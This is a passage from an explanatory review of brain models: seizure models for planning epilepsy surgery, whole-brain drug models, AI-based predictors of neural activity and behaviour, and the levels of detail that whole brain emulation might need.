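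τ dA/dt = −A + S(wA + I),

where S is the curve, w is the strength of the population's excitation of itself, I is the input from elsewhere and τ sets how quickly the population responds.

Suppose S(u) = 1/(1 + e<sup>4−u</sup>), w is 8 and there is no outside input. The population can settle with either 2% or 98% of its neurons active. If it starts at 2%, activity stays low until the outside input exceeds about 1.1, then jumps to the high state. The linear models that did best on recordings of the resting brain can't switch between two stable states.

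The equation treats the neurons as interchangeable, assuming that they all receive the same average input and that their individual variations cancel out. It also ignores whether the cells fire in step, which is a problem for epilepsy because many neurons fire together during a seizure. Some newer neural mass models track synchrony as well as average activity, and *Patient-Specific Network Connectivity Combined With a Next Generation Neural Mass Model* combines one of these models with patients' own brain wiring. Jirsa's team instead chose equations that reproduce the course of a recorded seizure, without deriving them from the behaviour of neurons.

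### Building one patient's network

Wang, Woodman and colleagues describe in *Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP)* how they build each patient's model. Software divides an ordinary MRI scan of the brain into 162 regions. Each covers about 16 square centimetres of cortex on average, which would contain roughly 100 million neurons.

A second type of scan, diffusion MRI, measures how water moves through the brain. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so a program can trace the fibres' likely paths. It draws 15 million paths and counts how many connect each pair of regions. The team divides every count by the largest one, so connection strengths run from 0 to 1. The scan doesn't show which way signals travel along a path, or whether they excite or inhibit the cells at the other end.

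### A model of a seizure

Each region runs a model called the Epileptor, which Jirsa and colleagues published in 2014. Its full version has six variables. Two produce fast electrical discharges, two produce slower spike-and-wave patterns, one smooths the signals between them, and a very slow one starts and stops the seizure. To fit the model to patients, the team uses a version with only two variables:

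dx/dt = 4.1 − x³ − 2x² − z

τ dz/dt = 4(x − x<sub>0</sub>) − z − K Σ<sub>j</sub> C<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>j</sub> − x)

x is the region's activity, z is the slow variable and x<sub>0</sub> is the region's excitability. C<sub>j</sub> is the strength of the connection to region j, x<sub>j</sub> is that region's activity, and K scales all the connections by the same factor.

Because z changes slowly, x has time to settle at a value where dx/dt is zero. When z is between 2.91 and 4.1, x has two stable values. The low one represents normal activity and the high one represents a seizure.

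In a region with no connections and an excitability of −1.6, z falls during normal activity. Once z drops below 2.91, the low state disappears and x jumps to the high one, which starts a seizure. The jump makes z rise again, and when z passes 4.1 the high state disappears and the seizure ends. If the excitability is −2.2, z stops falling at 2.95, just before the tipping point, and the region never has a seizure by itself. An unconnected region has seizures by itself only if its excitability is above −2.06.

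Whether a region starts seizures depends on its connections as well as its excitability. Suppose the region with an excitability of −2.2 has a neighbour whose activity is at 0.5 during a seizure. If K times the strength of their connection is 0.35, the neighbour lowers z below 2.91 and the seizure spreads. A quiet neighbour can prevent a seizure in a region that would otherwise start one.

### Working back from the electrodes

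Doctors record seizures with stereo-EEG, in which they insert thin electrodes deep into the brain. Each electrode has 10 to 18 contacts, and each contact picks up a mixture of signals from the regions around it. In the VEP model, the weight of a region's signal falls with the square of its distance from the contact. If two regions of equal size are 10 and 20 millimetres away, the nearer one counts four times as much. An activity of 1 in the nearer region therefore gives the same reading as an activity of 4 in the farther one. A second contact near the farther region would distinguish the two cases, but patients don't always have one there.

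The team reduces each recording to a curve that shows how the power of the fast activity rises and falls. It then uses Bayesian inference to find excitabilities that make the simulated curves match the recorded ones. The prior can come from the electrode signals, a lesion visible on MRI or the doctors' hypothesis. Each region gets an epileptogenicity value between 0 and 1, based on how soon it starts to seize in the fitted model. In the study described below, Makhalova, Medina Villalon and others on the team count a region as epileptogenic if its value is above 0.5.

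For one patient, a woman with seizures that seemed to come from the left frontal lobe, the method picked out three regions. Four other regions had several separate peaks in their posterior distributions, because different patterns of brain activity would have produced similar recordings. When Wang and colleagues removed the connections between regions and fitted the model again without prior information, it no longer identified two of the three. The patient's wiring scan therefore added information that the electrodes alone did not provide.

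Nobody knows for certain where a real patient's seizures start, so the team also tested the method on simulated patients. Wang and colleagues simulated seizures at 260,000 points across the cortex, each representing about a square millimetre, and generated the signals that electrodes would have recorded. The 162-region model correctly identified the three regions where the seizures began. *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort* (Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later presented 30 virtual patients, built from the data of 30 real ones, for tests of this kind. Such tests suggest that merging the points within a region can be harmless when the aim is to find where seizures start. They can't show that the Epileptor describes real seizures correctly, because the test data also came from the Epileptor.

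### Comparing the model with surgery

Makhalova, Medina Villalon and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual epileptic patient brain modeling*, applied the method to 53 patients whom doctors had already examined with implanted electrodes. On average, clinicians had also identified 64% of the regions that the model flagged, and the model flagged 44% of the regions that clinicians had identified. Agreement with clinicians is an imperfect test because the model is supposed to improve their judgement.

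Surgical outcomes are a better test. Of the 53 patients, 28 had an operation, and 14 of those became free of disabling seizures.

| | Seizure-free (14 patients) | Not seizure-free (14 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the clinicians' regions that surgeons removed | 92% | 67% |
| Share of the model's regions that surgeons removed | 91% | 55% |
| Regions that only the model flagged and surgeons left in place, per patient | 0.07 | 1.64 |

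The last row is the best evidence that the model adds to the clinicians' assessment. It amounts to 24 regions that the clinicians had missed, one among all the seizure-free patients and 23 among the others. Surgery had failed in most of the patients who had these regions.

But the result doesn't prove that removing those regions would have helped. If a patient's seizures involve a large part of the brain, the model may flag more regions and surgery may be more likely to fail, even if the extra regions are harmless. Makhalova and colleagues suggest that some of the extra regions could be hubs that spread seizures without starting them. The same two clinicians, both co-authors of the study, identified the epileptogenic regions and judged how much of each region surgeons had removed.

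The model may also miss regions that matter. Surgeons had removed all the regions the model identified in 11 of the seizure-free patients, but in four of these they also removed regions that clinicians considered epileptogenic but the model had not identified. All of these additional regions contained a lesion visible on MRI. Either the surgeons removed more than they needed to, or following the model would have led them to remove too little.

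Wang and colleagues measured the percentage of the model's flagged regions that surgeons had left in place in 25 patients. The average was 2.8% in seizure-free patients and 40.7% in the others. For regions flagged by the Epileptogenicity Index, a simpler score based on when and how strongly fast activity appears at each electrode, the average in seizure-free patients was 14.9%. Large operations make these percentages look better, though, because a surgeon who removes a lot of tissue is likely to remove whatever the model flagged.

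The model can also simulate an operation. Surgeons removed two of the three regions that the model had identified in the woman with left frontal seizures, along with some tissue that was in the way. She then had fewer seizures but they didn't stop, and simulating the same operation gave a similar result. In a second patient, surgeons removed 19 regions and the seizures stopped. In simulations, removing four to six would have been enough, depending on K. Fewer regions had to be removed when the connections were stronger, perhaps because the remaining healthy regions held back their neighbours more. Nobody can test this prediction in the patient, because surgeons removed all 19 regions.

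### The EPINOV trial

Patients with widespread epilepsy may do badly whatever the model finds, and a trial can address this problem. The French EPINOV trial randomly assigns patients to two groups and gives the model's results to the surgical team in only one. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* gives its size as 356 patients from 11 centres. The copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah defines success as no seizures and no disabling side effects 12 months after treatment, and dates the first participant to June 2019.

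MedicalExpo e-Magazine reports that the team has finished recruiting and treating patients. At the 2025 EBRAINS summit, Jirsa presented first insights from the trial and a colleague described two individual cases. EBRAINS expected the evaluation phase to end by late 2026 and data analysis in Marseille to follow, so the comparison between the two groups is not yet available. The software company VB-Tech must also validate its commercial version before hospitals can use it.

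The trial could miss a modest benefit. With 178 patients in each group and a normal success rate of 50%, it would detect a rise to 65% about four times out of five, but a rise to 60% only about half the time. If some patients turn out to be unsuitable for surgery, the trial will be even less likely to detect a difference.

### Too many parameters, or too complicated a model?

The VEP model has an unknown excitability for each of its 162 regions, and the electrodes cover only part of the brain. Many settings could therefore fit a patient's recordings, as with the crab circuits. The prior can also affect the answer. For the woman with left frontal seizures, one further region was a candidate, but Wang and colleagues rejected it after comparing results from four priors.

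The team responds by showing how uncertain the estimates are. It fits the model 100 times, each time leaving out the data from one randomly chosen contact, and reports how much each region's value varies. This reveals when an estimate depends on a single contact, but not when all 100 fits share the same mistake. The main comparison also included only 28 operated patients, which leaves few outcomes to check the model against. For example, the model's agreement with clinicians was 77% in seizure-free patients and 63% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

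Simpler methods may work just as well. In an epidemic model, a region can catch a seizure from a connected region much as a person catches an infection, so the model doesn't need to simulate electrical activity. *The role of epidemic spreading in seizure dynamics and epilepsy surgery* fitted such models to 15 patients and found that they could reproduce the main features of how each patient's seizures spread. *Individualized epidemic spreading models predict epilepsy surgery outcomes* (Millán, van Straaten and colleagues, 2024) then used the approach to predict the results of surgery. Kini and colleagues (2019) predicted outcomes from networks based on electrode recordings, without simulating seizures.

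An even simpler predictor is the proportion of the seizure-onset zone (the tissue where seizures appear to start) that surgeons remove. *Quantifying the Effect of Seizure-Onset Zone Resection on Epilepsy Surgery Outcome* (Abdallah, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examines this proportion using statistics suited to the small samples typical of the field.

The VEP model can estimate activity in places without electrodes. Of the 84 regions that only the model flagged in the 53 patients, 25 had no electrode. It also lets doctors compare possible operations. This is an advantage over a score computed at each electrode, but a smaller one over epidemic models, which can also suggest alternative operations. The VEP model also takes more work to use. According to MedicalExpo e-Magazine, building one patient's model takes about 48 hours, not counting the scans.

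EPINOV won't show whether the extra detail is worthwhile, because its control group receives no model. A positive result would show that the VEP model helps surgeons, but not that they need to simulate a seizure. To test that, researchers would have to run the VEP model, an epidemic model and a simple electrode score on the same patients' data before surgery, and compare the predictions afterwards.

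### When the regions need a receptor map

The VEP model is made up of brain regions, which a surgeon acts on, but it doesn't contain the receptors that a drug acts on. LSD, for example, activates several types of serotonin receptor, including 2A. In *Whole-Brain Multimodal Neuroimaging Model Using Serotonin Receptor Maps Explains Non-linear Functional Effects*, Deco, Cruzat and colleagues (2018) added a map of the 2A receptors to a whole-brain model to reproduce LSD's effects on healthy volunteers.

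Each region in their model has one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons, and the connections between regions come from diffusion MRI. The team first fitted the model to brain scans of volunteers who had taken a placebo. They then changed each region's gain, which is how strongly its neurons respond to a given input, in proportion to the density of 2A receptors there. The densities came from PET scans, which detect a weakly radioactive tracer that binds to the receptors.

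The map added only one unknown number, the scale that converts receptor density into a change in gain. When the scale was zero, the model matched the placebo scans but not the scans of volunteers on LSD. Raising the scale improved the match with the LSD scans.

A general increase in gain could have produced this improvement without any contribution from the map. To test this, Deco and colleagues replaced the real map with a uniform one, which gives every region the same density, and with shuffled ones, which assign the real densities to the wrong regions.

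| Region | Gain with the real map | Gain with a shuffled map | Gain with a uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The average gain is 1.10 in every column. If the real map gives a better match than the uniform one, the differences between regions matter. If it also gives a better match than the shuffled maps, it matters which region has which density. The real map gave a better match in both comparisons, so receptor density contained information that the wiring and an overall change in gain did not.

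These tests don't show that the 2A receptor is the only one involved. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar receptor densities, and shuffling destroys this pattern, so another smooth map might also beat the shuffled ones. Deco and colleagues therefore tried maps of three other serotonin receptors and of the protein that removes serotonin from synapses. The review *From neurotransmitters to networks* reports that the 2A map gave the best match, with the 1A map a close second. The 1A receptor mostly quietens neurons, whereas the 2A receptor mostly excites them, so a good match doesn't show what a receptor does inside a cell.

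Blocking the 2A receptor provides stronger evidence of its role. *Changes in global and thalamic brain connectivity in LSD-induced altered states* compared volunteers' brains on LSD, on LSD with ketanserin (a drug that blocks 2A receptors) and on a placebo. It attributed LSD's effects on both the brain and subjective experience to the 2A receptor.

A model may need the receptor map for some of a drug's effects but not for others. In another whole-brain model of psychedelic drugs, the regions' anatomical connections explained how much more varied each region's activity became better than the density of 2A receptors did, which was a poor predictor.

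### Skipping the levels in between

Receptors are about ten million times smaller than the whole brain. Deco's model connects the two without representing ion channels, dendrites or individual neurons, and summarises what happens in between with a single number. This works if the drug affects a region's activity only by changing its gain. In Woodward's terms, the cellular details are conditionally irrelevant once the gain is known. But if a drug also changed how long synaptic currents last, as a drug that acts on NMDA receptors can, two regions with the same gain could behave differently and the model would not capture the difference.

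The VEP model also skips levels. It connects regions to a patient's seizures, and each region's excitability stands for everything inside it that makes a seizure more likely. A surgeon can remove the region without knowing whether the cause is a faulty channel or a loss of inhibitory cells, but a doctor choosing a drug might need to know, because the two faults could need different treatments.

*Biophysically inspired mean-field model of neuronal populations driven by ion-exchange mechanisms* (Rabuffo, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) restores some of the missing detail by deriving the equations for a population from neurons that exchange ions with the fluid around them. The researchers want to let whole-brain models represent disorders such as epilepsy in terms of ions, and to look for treatments that act on those ions. But the added detail means the model contains more quantities that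 doctors can't easily measure in a patient.

Skipping levels also makes prediction harder than explanation. Deco's team chose the scale for LSD by comparing the model with scans of people who had already taken the drug. To predict how a new drug would affect a patient, a modeller would have to estimate the scale before anyone had taken the drug, perhaps from how strongly it binds to its receptors and how it changes the firing of single neurons. A map built from other people's brains might not suit the patient either. *Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD* partly addresses this problem by fitting a similar model to each volunteer. The fitted models captured individual differences in the brain's response that were related to changes in the volunteers' consciousness, but they could be fitted only after the volunteers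 had taken the drug.

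## Can models that leave out the biology predict better?

Deco's model of LSD reduces everything between a receptor and a brain region to one number, and other models contain no biological parts at all. Researchers give a flexible artificial neural network the same input a brain received, such as a video or a question, and adjust the network until it reproduces the resulting brain activity or behaviour. The networks that imitate a single simulated neuron are fitted in the same way. In 2025 and 2026 researchers published much larger versions, fitted to tens of thousands of mouse neurons, to brain scans of hundreds of people and to ten million human choices. These models often predict better than earlier ones, but some kinds of prediction are much harder than others.

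### Three kinds of prediction

The easiest test of a model is to predict more data from the same conditions. A researcher fits the model to most of a data set and uses it to predict the rest. Predicting what happens under new conditions, such as a type of image that the training data didn't include, is harder. Predicting the effect of an intervention on the brain itself, such as silencing a group of cells, is usually harder still.

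Suppose a brain region responds to faces, and a researcher fits a model to scans of people watching films. Faces and voices usually occur together in films, so a model that wrongly attributes the response to voices would predict the region's response to another film almost as well as a correct model would. Showing people photographs of faces in silence would reveal the error, because the region would respond when the wrong model predicted no response.

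Now suppose the researcher has corrected the model and found that the response is always 2s, where s is the strength of the visual signal. The signal might reach the region along pathway A, along pathway B, or half along each. All three circuits produce 2s for every picture, so recording responses to pictures can't distinguish them. Cutting pathway B would leave the response at 2s if A carries the whole signal, reduce it to s if they share it, and reduce it to zero if B carries it all. The fitted model doesn't represent the pathways, so it can't predict which of these would happen.

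### A model of the mouse's visual cortex

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. The mice watched natural videos while a microscope tracked calcium signals from about 66,000 neurons. Researchers train a foundation model on a large, varied data set and then adapt it to new uses.

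The network has four parts. One uses the position of the mouse's eyes to calculate what it can see, and another processes its running and pupil size, which affect how strongly the visual cortex responds. The core, the largest part, converts the video and these signals into 512 features. The last part predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the features at one place in the image. The network uses the same core for all the mice, with separate weights for each neuron.

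To test the model on new animals, the team froze the core and fitted the other parts to four more mice. They scored it by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings. Networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than 60 minutes of data to score above 0.65 in every mouse. Networks with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes.

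The model also predicted responses to still images, flashing dots, moving noise and drifting striped patches, although it was trained only on natural videos. For the striped patches, its score passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of video data from a new mouse, while the networks trained from scratch needed over an hour of data. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most to edges at a particular angle. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, the best angle in the model typically differed from the best angle in the mouse by only 4 degrees.

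The model also contained information about anatomy, although it had not been trained on any. In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse and then reconstructed the same cubic millimetre of tissue with an electron microscope. Wang and colleagues fitted their model to these recordings and used each neuron's 512 weights to predict which of 11 types of excitatory cell it was. They were right 32% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing.

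This result could have been an artefact. The cell types lie at different depths and recordings become noisier with depth, so the weights might have reflected only how deep a cell was. The team therefore tested whether adding the weights improved predictions made from depth alone, and it did. Other MICrONS studies used the same weights to predict which neurons connect to each other, beyond what the distance between them explains.

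Cells of different types evidently respond to videos in somewhat different ways, but this correlation doesn't tell us what would happen if an experimenter silenced one type. The recordings covered only excitatory neurons, so the model has no inhibitory cells to silence. Wang and colleagues also note that the mice were watching passively, so the model may not apply to a mouse using its vision to do something.

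### Predicting brain scans of people watching films

The 2025 Algonauts competition tested models on both familiar and new kinds of material. According to *Multimodal Recurrent Ensembles for Predicting Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies (Algonauts 2025)* (2025), contestants received 65 hours of functional MRI from people who had watched six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and four films. They first predicted responses to the seventh season, but the final ranking depended on two hours of films unlike those in the training data. The model in *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025), developed at Meta, placed first among 263 teams.

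*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, the team's new version. Three existing AI models, one each for video, sound and text, convert a film into features, and a further network uses these to predict activity across the brain. The team trained it on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people and tested it on 695 others from four studies.

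The model predicted the average response of a group of people who were not in its training data better than most individual members' scans did. In the study with the clearest recordings, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group average, about twice that of a typical member's scan. But single scans are a weak benchmark because they are very noisy. If the response that people share makes up only 4% of the variance in one person's scan, that scan would have a correlation of about 0.19 with the average of 175 other people. A model could then reach 0.4 while explaining less than a fifth of the variance in the shared response.

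TRIBE v2 also beat a linear model that received the same features, whereas Nozari and colleagues had found linear models best for the resting brain. The two results are compatible because Nozari's team predicted each person's next brain state from that person's own past activity, while TRIBE v2 predicts responses to a known film and pools data from many people. TRIBE v2's accuracy was still rising when its training data ran out. The linear model it beat also depended on features from three large nonlinear networks, so only its last step was linear.

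The team then ran classic experiments on the model. They showed it pictures for a second at a time and compared the predicted activity with scans of volunteers. The model identified the known areas for faces, places, bodies and written words. It also correctly predicted that sentences would produce more activity on the left side of the brain than lists of unconnected words. Flashed pictures are very different from films, so these conditions were new to the model. However, the effects it reproduced are some of the best established in the field, and it would be more convincing if the model predicted a result that nobody expected.

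d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't model behaviour or disease. It has no input for a drug or a lesion.

### A language model of human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur to predict what people do. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they rewrote as text. The collection contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, in tasks that involve gambling, memory, learning and planning. Each text describes one participant's whole session, and they trained the model only to predict that participant's responses.

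They tested it on participants it had not seen, and then on experiments unlike those in Psych-101. One changed the story in a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets. Another offered three options in a task that normally has two, and a third tested logical reasoning, which they had deliberately kept out of the training data. The table converts the models' scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the response a person made.

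| Test | Centaur | Llama before the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments in Psych-101 that allowed a comparison. In these tests it had the participant's real previous choices to work from. In a harder test, Binz and colleagues made it continue from its own choices. In a task with two slot machines it averaged 54.1 points, close to the 52.8 that people scored, and it explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. Binz and colleagues simulated only a few tasks this way.

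They also found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of 94 people doing the magic-carpet task, or an abstract version of it, better than Llama's did. The extra training had used only behaviour, so learning to predict choices seems to have made the network slightly more brain-like. The improvement was tiny when predicting brain scans of people reading sentences.

### What critics say about Centaur

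Much of Centaur's success may come from predicting people's habits. Suppose someone ignores the task and repeats their last choice 80% of the time. A model that uses only this habit would give their choices a typical probability of 61%, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur beat the specialised models even when the text described no task. They also found that Centaur did worse than those models in other tasks when the record of past choices was removed.

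*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), by researchers at Zhejiang University, reports similar tests on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Without the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. Given only the list of choices, it beat them on two. It also beat them on all four when the instructions said always to choose the option J, which the researchers take as evidence that it doesn't understand instructions. This last test is less convincing because the text still described a participant who was not always choosing J, so a good predictor of that person would ignore the instruction.

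Centaur predicted best with the original text, so it uses some information about the task. The results also suggest that the specialised models were a weak comparison. Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model a single set of parameters for all participants, so it couldn't adjust to one person's habits, whereas Centaur could use that person's whole record.

Other critics object to what Binz and colleagues conclude from the predictions. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) praise the data set but argue that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition. A theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes, whereas Centaur's method could fit data showing the opposite of any known effect, as long as the data had a pattern. Binz and colleagues had shown that the trained model learned something specific to people,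 since it was right 64% of the time about how people would behave in economic games but only 35% about an artificial player. Orr and colleagues' objection is to the method, which they argue would have learned the artificial player just as readily from the right data.

They also point out that nobody has tested people on the text versions of the experiments that Centaur reads. Some of the original experiments used pictures or strict time limits, so Centaur and the human participants were not always doing the same task.

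### Models with only a few units

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar took the opposite approach in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), using networks that often had only one to four units. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next. Each unit holds one number that changes from trial to trial, such as how strongly an animal currently prefers one option.

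In one task, two monkeys chose between an option that paid off 70% of the time and one that paid off 30%, and the odds sometimes swapped without warning. The team fitted small networks to each monkey's choices. Networks with two units predicted the choices best, and larger ones did no better, which suggests that two numbers are enough to summarise what a monkey's past implies for its next choice. Across eight data sets from monkeys, rats, mice and people, the small networks outperformed existing models of learning with the same number of changing variables, although some improvements were modest.

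Small networks still need a lot of data. Those with one or two units have 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in the usual models, and they needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to predict better than those models. People in such experiments often complete fewer than 200. The team therefore trained one large network on everyone's data, then trained a small network for each person to match the large network's probabilities. A probability of 0.7 is more informative than a single choice, so the small networks could learn from fewer trials. In mice, this reduced the number needed from 3,000 to 350. The human tasks were more complicated, and networks with 5 to 20 units predicted people's choices best.

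Because the networks are so small, researchers can plot how each number changes and see which rule the network has learned. In standard models, an option's value falls towards zero when choosing it brings no reward. In the networks fitted to a monkey's choices, it moved towards the other option's value instead. Suppose option A is worth 0.8 and option B is worth 0.2, and each unrewarded choice of A moves its value a quarter of the way to zero under the standard rule, or to B's value under the new one. After five such choices, A is worth 0.19 under the standard rule, slightly less than B. Under the new rule it is worth 0.34, and it never falls below B however many times it goes unrewarded. When Ji-An and colleagues added the new rule to a standard model, the model predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did.

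Small networks can therefore be both accurate and interpretable, at least for simple choices. But each network applies to one subject in one task, and the tests used trials from the same subjects under the same conditions. A network fitted to the monkey's choices between two options cannot predict what the animal will do in a different task.

### Is prediction enough?

None of the four models has faced a test in which someone changed the brain.

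| Model | More of the same | New conditions | Intervention on the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex | New natural videos | New mice, artificial patterns, still images | No test |
| TRIBE v2 | New scans of the training participants | New people, new studies, classic experiments | No test |
| Centaur | New participants in familiar experiments | New stories, numbers of options and types of task | No test |
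| Small recurrent networks | New trials by the same subjects | No test on new tasks | No test |

For some purposes this doesn't matter. Musslick (2025) compares simulated participants with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins accurately without modelling how they fold. A researcher who wants to choose the most promising of ten experiments needs a realistic forecast of the results, whatever produces it. Researchers can also show new videos to the model of the MICrONS mouse, even though the mouse is dead.

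Accurate prediction can also help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues looked at an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts. An AI system suggested a rule: choose the product with more positive ratings, and use the most reliable expert to break a tie. The rule scored 181.7 on a measure of error, against 72.5 for Centaur, so people's choices were far more predictable than the rule implied. In the cases that only Centaur predicted, people chose a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Binz and colleagues changed the rule to a weighted mixture of the two considerations, and its score fell to 71.7, making it as accurate as Centaur while still easy to understand.

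The case against relying on prediction is that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In the digital sphinx, for example, a worm's brain appeared to make a fly walk. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's responses can't show that Centaur thinks as they do, since a system without cognition could give the same answers. Whittington and Dorrell mention networks that learned to do modular arithmetic, the kind used for hours on a clock, by turning numbers into waves. A person could get the same answers without using waves.

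This becomes a practical problem when conditions change. In the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. They recommend recording what happens when researchers stimulate or silence cells.

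Such data could also improve models without biological parts. If the researcher in the earlier example had recordings from before and after someone cut pathway B, a network could learn the effect of that cut, but it still couldn't predict the effect of cutting pathway A. A model that represents both pathways could, if it has the right strengths for them. The fly brain model of Shiu and colleagues represents pathways in this way, which is how it could predict the effects of activating particular cell types without training on those experiments.

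The mouse visual cortex would be a good place to compare the two approaches, because Billeh and colleagues' simulation of it contains several classes of inhibitory neuron. Researchers could silence one class in living mice as they watch videos, and see whether the simulation predicts the change in the excitatory cells. Wang and colleagues' network would probably predict the responses better before the silencing, but could predict them afterwards only if it were retrained on recordings from mice with those cells silenced.

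## Which levels would be needed to reproduce a whole brain in a computer?

A computer model that reproduces a whole brain must predict everything the animal would do, learn and remember, as well as the effect of silencing any class of its cells. To predict that effect, the model must contain those cells. Reproducing a whole brain therefore leaves less room for omitting detail than any other purpose, and researchers disagree about how much could be omitted.

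### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing. An emulator for an old games console imitates what the console's processor does to each bit, so it can run games written for that console. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* (2020) points out that the console's circuits and the quality of its silicon shouldn't matter for this. An emulation has to produce a system's outputs through the same internal steps, at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation only has to match the outputs.

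Suppose a cell receives a pulse every 10 milliseconds and fires on every third one. One model counts the pulses, another fires every 30 milliseconds, and both match the cell's firing. If we leave out one pulse, the cell and the counting model both fire 10 milliseconds late, but the other model fires on schedule. The counting model is an emulation at the level of pulses and spikes, though not at the level of ion channels.

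Even a good emulation would not repeat a brain's activity spike for spike. Circuits of as few as three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two copies keep growing. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random variation, so that the emulation does something the original might have done.

An emulation could succeed to different degrees. A species-generic emulation would behave and learn as humans typically do. An emulation of an individual would resemble that person's brain more than any other, and would keep most of their memories and skills. Emulating an individual is harder because it depends on differences between people that a generic model can ignore.

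### Eleven rungs

At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, John Fiala proposed a series of levels at which someone might emulate a brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds something. The last column gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time.

| Rung | What the model represents | Operations per second |
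|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational modules, as in classic AI | no estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | no estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of populations of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and changing synapses | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each compartment | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10<sup>25</sup> |
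| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 8 | How proteins join into complexes | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 9 | Where those complexes are in the cell | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 10 | Movements of single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate |

Each estimate is the number of things to update, multiplied by the operations per update and the updates per second. For rung 5, that is 10<sup>15</sup> compartments × 1,000 operations × 10,000 updates, or 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second. For rung 4, it is 10<sup>15</sup> synapses × 10 operations × 1,000 updates, or 10<sup>19</sup>, although Sandberg and Bostrom's table gives 10<sup>18</sup>. The supercomputer El Capitan can do about 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so rung 5 would take nearly 7,000 such machines. Sandberg and Bostrom's more optimistic forecast was that a million dollars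 would buy enough computing power for rung 4 by 2019. That was far too early, since a leading supercomputer in the 2020s typically costs about $600 million.

Modelling the brain at a lower level takes more computing power, but the science is easier. Physicists understand how molecules move, whereas nobody has equations for what each region of the brain computes. A molecular model also requires an enormous number of simple facts, such as the position of each molecule, while a model at the highest levels requires a few very complicated ones.

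In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected an emulation to need rungs 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need details from rungs 8 or 9. Fiala argued that a model would need at least rung 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain. He thought it would probably need rung 6 or finer to include everything that ion channels, chemical signals inside cells and the randomness of synapses contribute to the brain's computations. The participants were a small group of invited experts with no emulation to test their views against.

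### What if there is no cut-off?

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan depends on scale separation. They assume that there is at least one scale between the atom and the whole brain at which a complete scan, plus rules for how neighbouring parts affect one another, is enough to reproduce what the brain does. A modeller could replace everything below that scale with something simpler. The cut-off might be at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength could replace the chemistry, or at the point where concentrations can replace individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom think it less likely that a model could replace small columns of cortical neurons with single units.

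*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) concludes that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if there is no scale at which the brain can be modelled without finer detail. A model that stopped at any scale would then miss influences from below, so its rules would not determine what happened next. Researchers could still simulate particular phenomena. A model of every molecule (rung 10) would avoid the problem in principle, but running it would take more than 10<sup>24</sup> supercomputers like El Capitan.

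A description without perfect closure could still be good enough if its errors stayed below the brain's own noise. The cut-off could also differ across the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a computer emulator can take shortcuts with ordinary arithmetic but may need a detailed model of the electronics to reproduce an analogue video effect. Similarly, a brain emulation might use point neurons in most places and compartment models only where dendrites matter.

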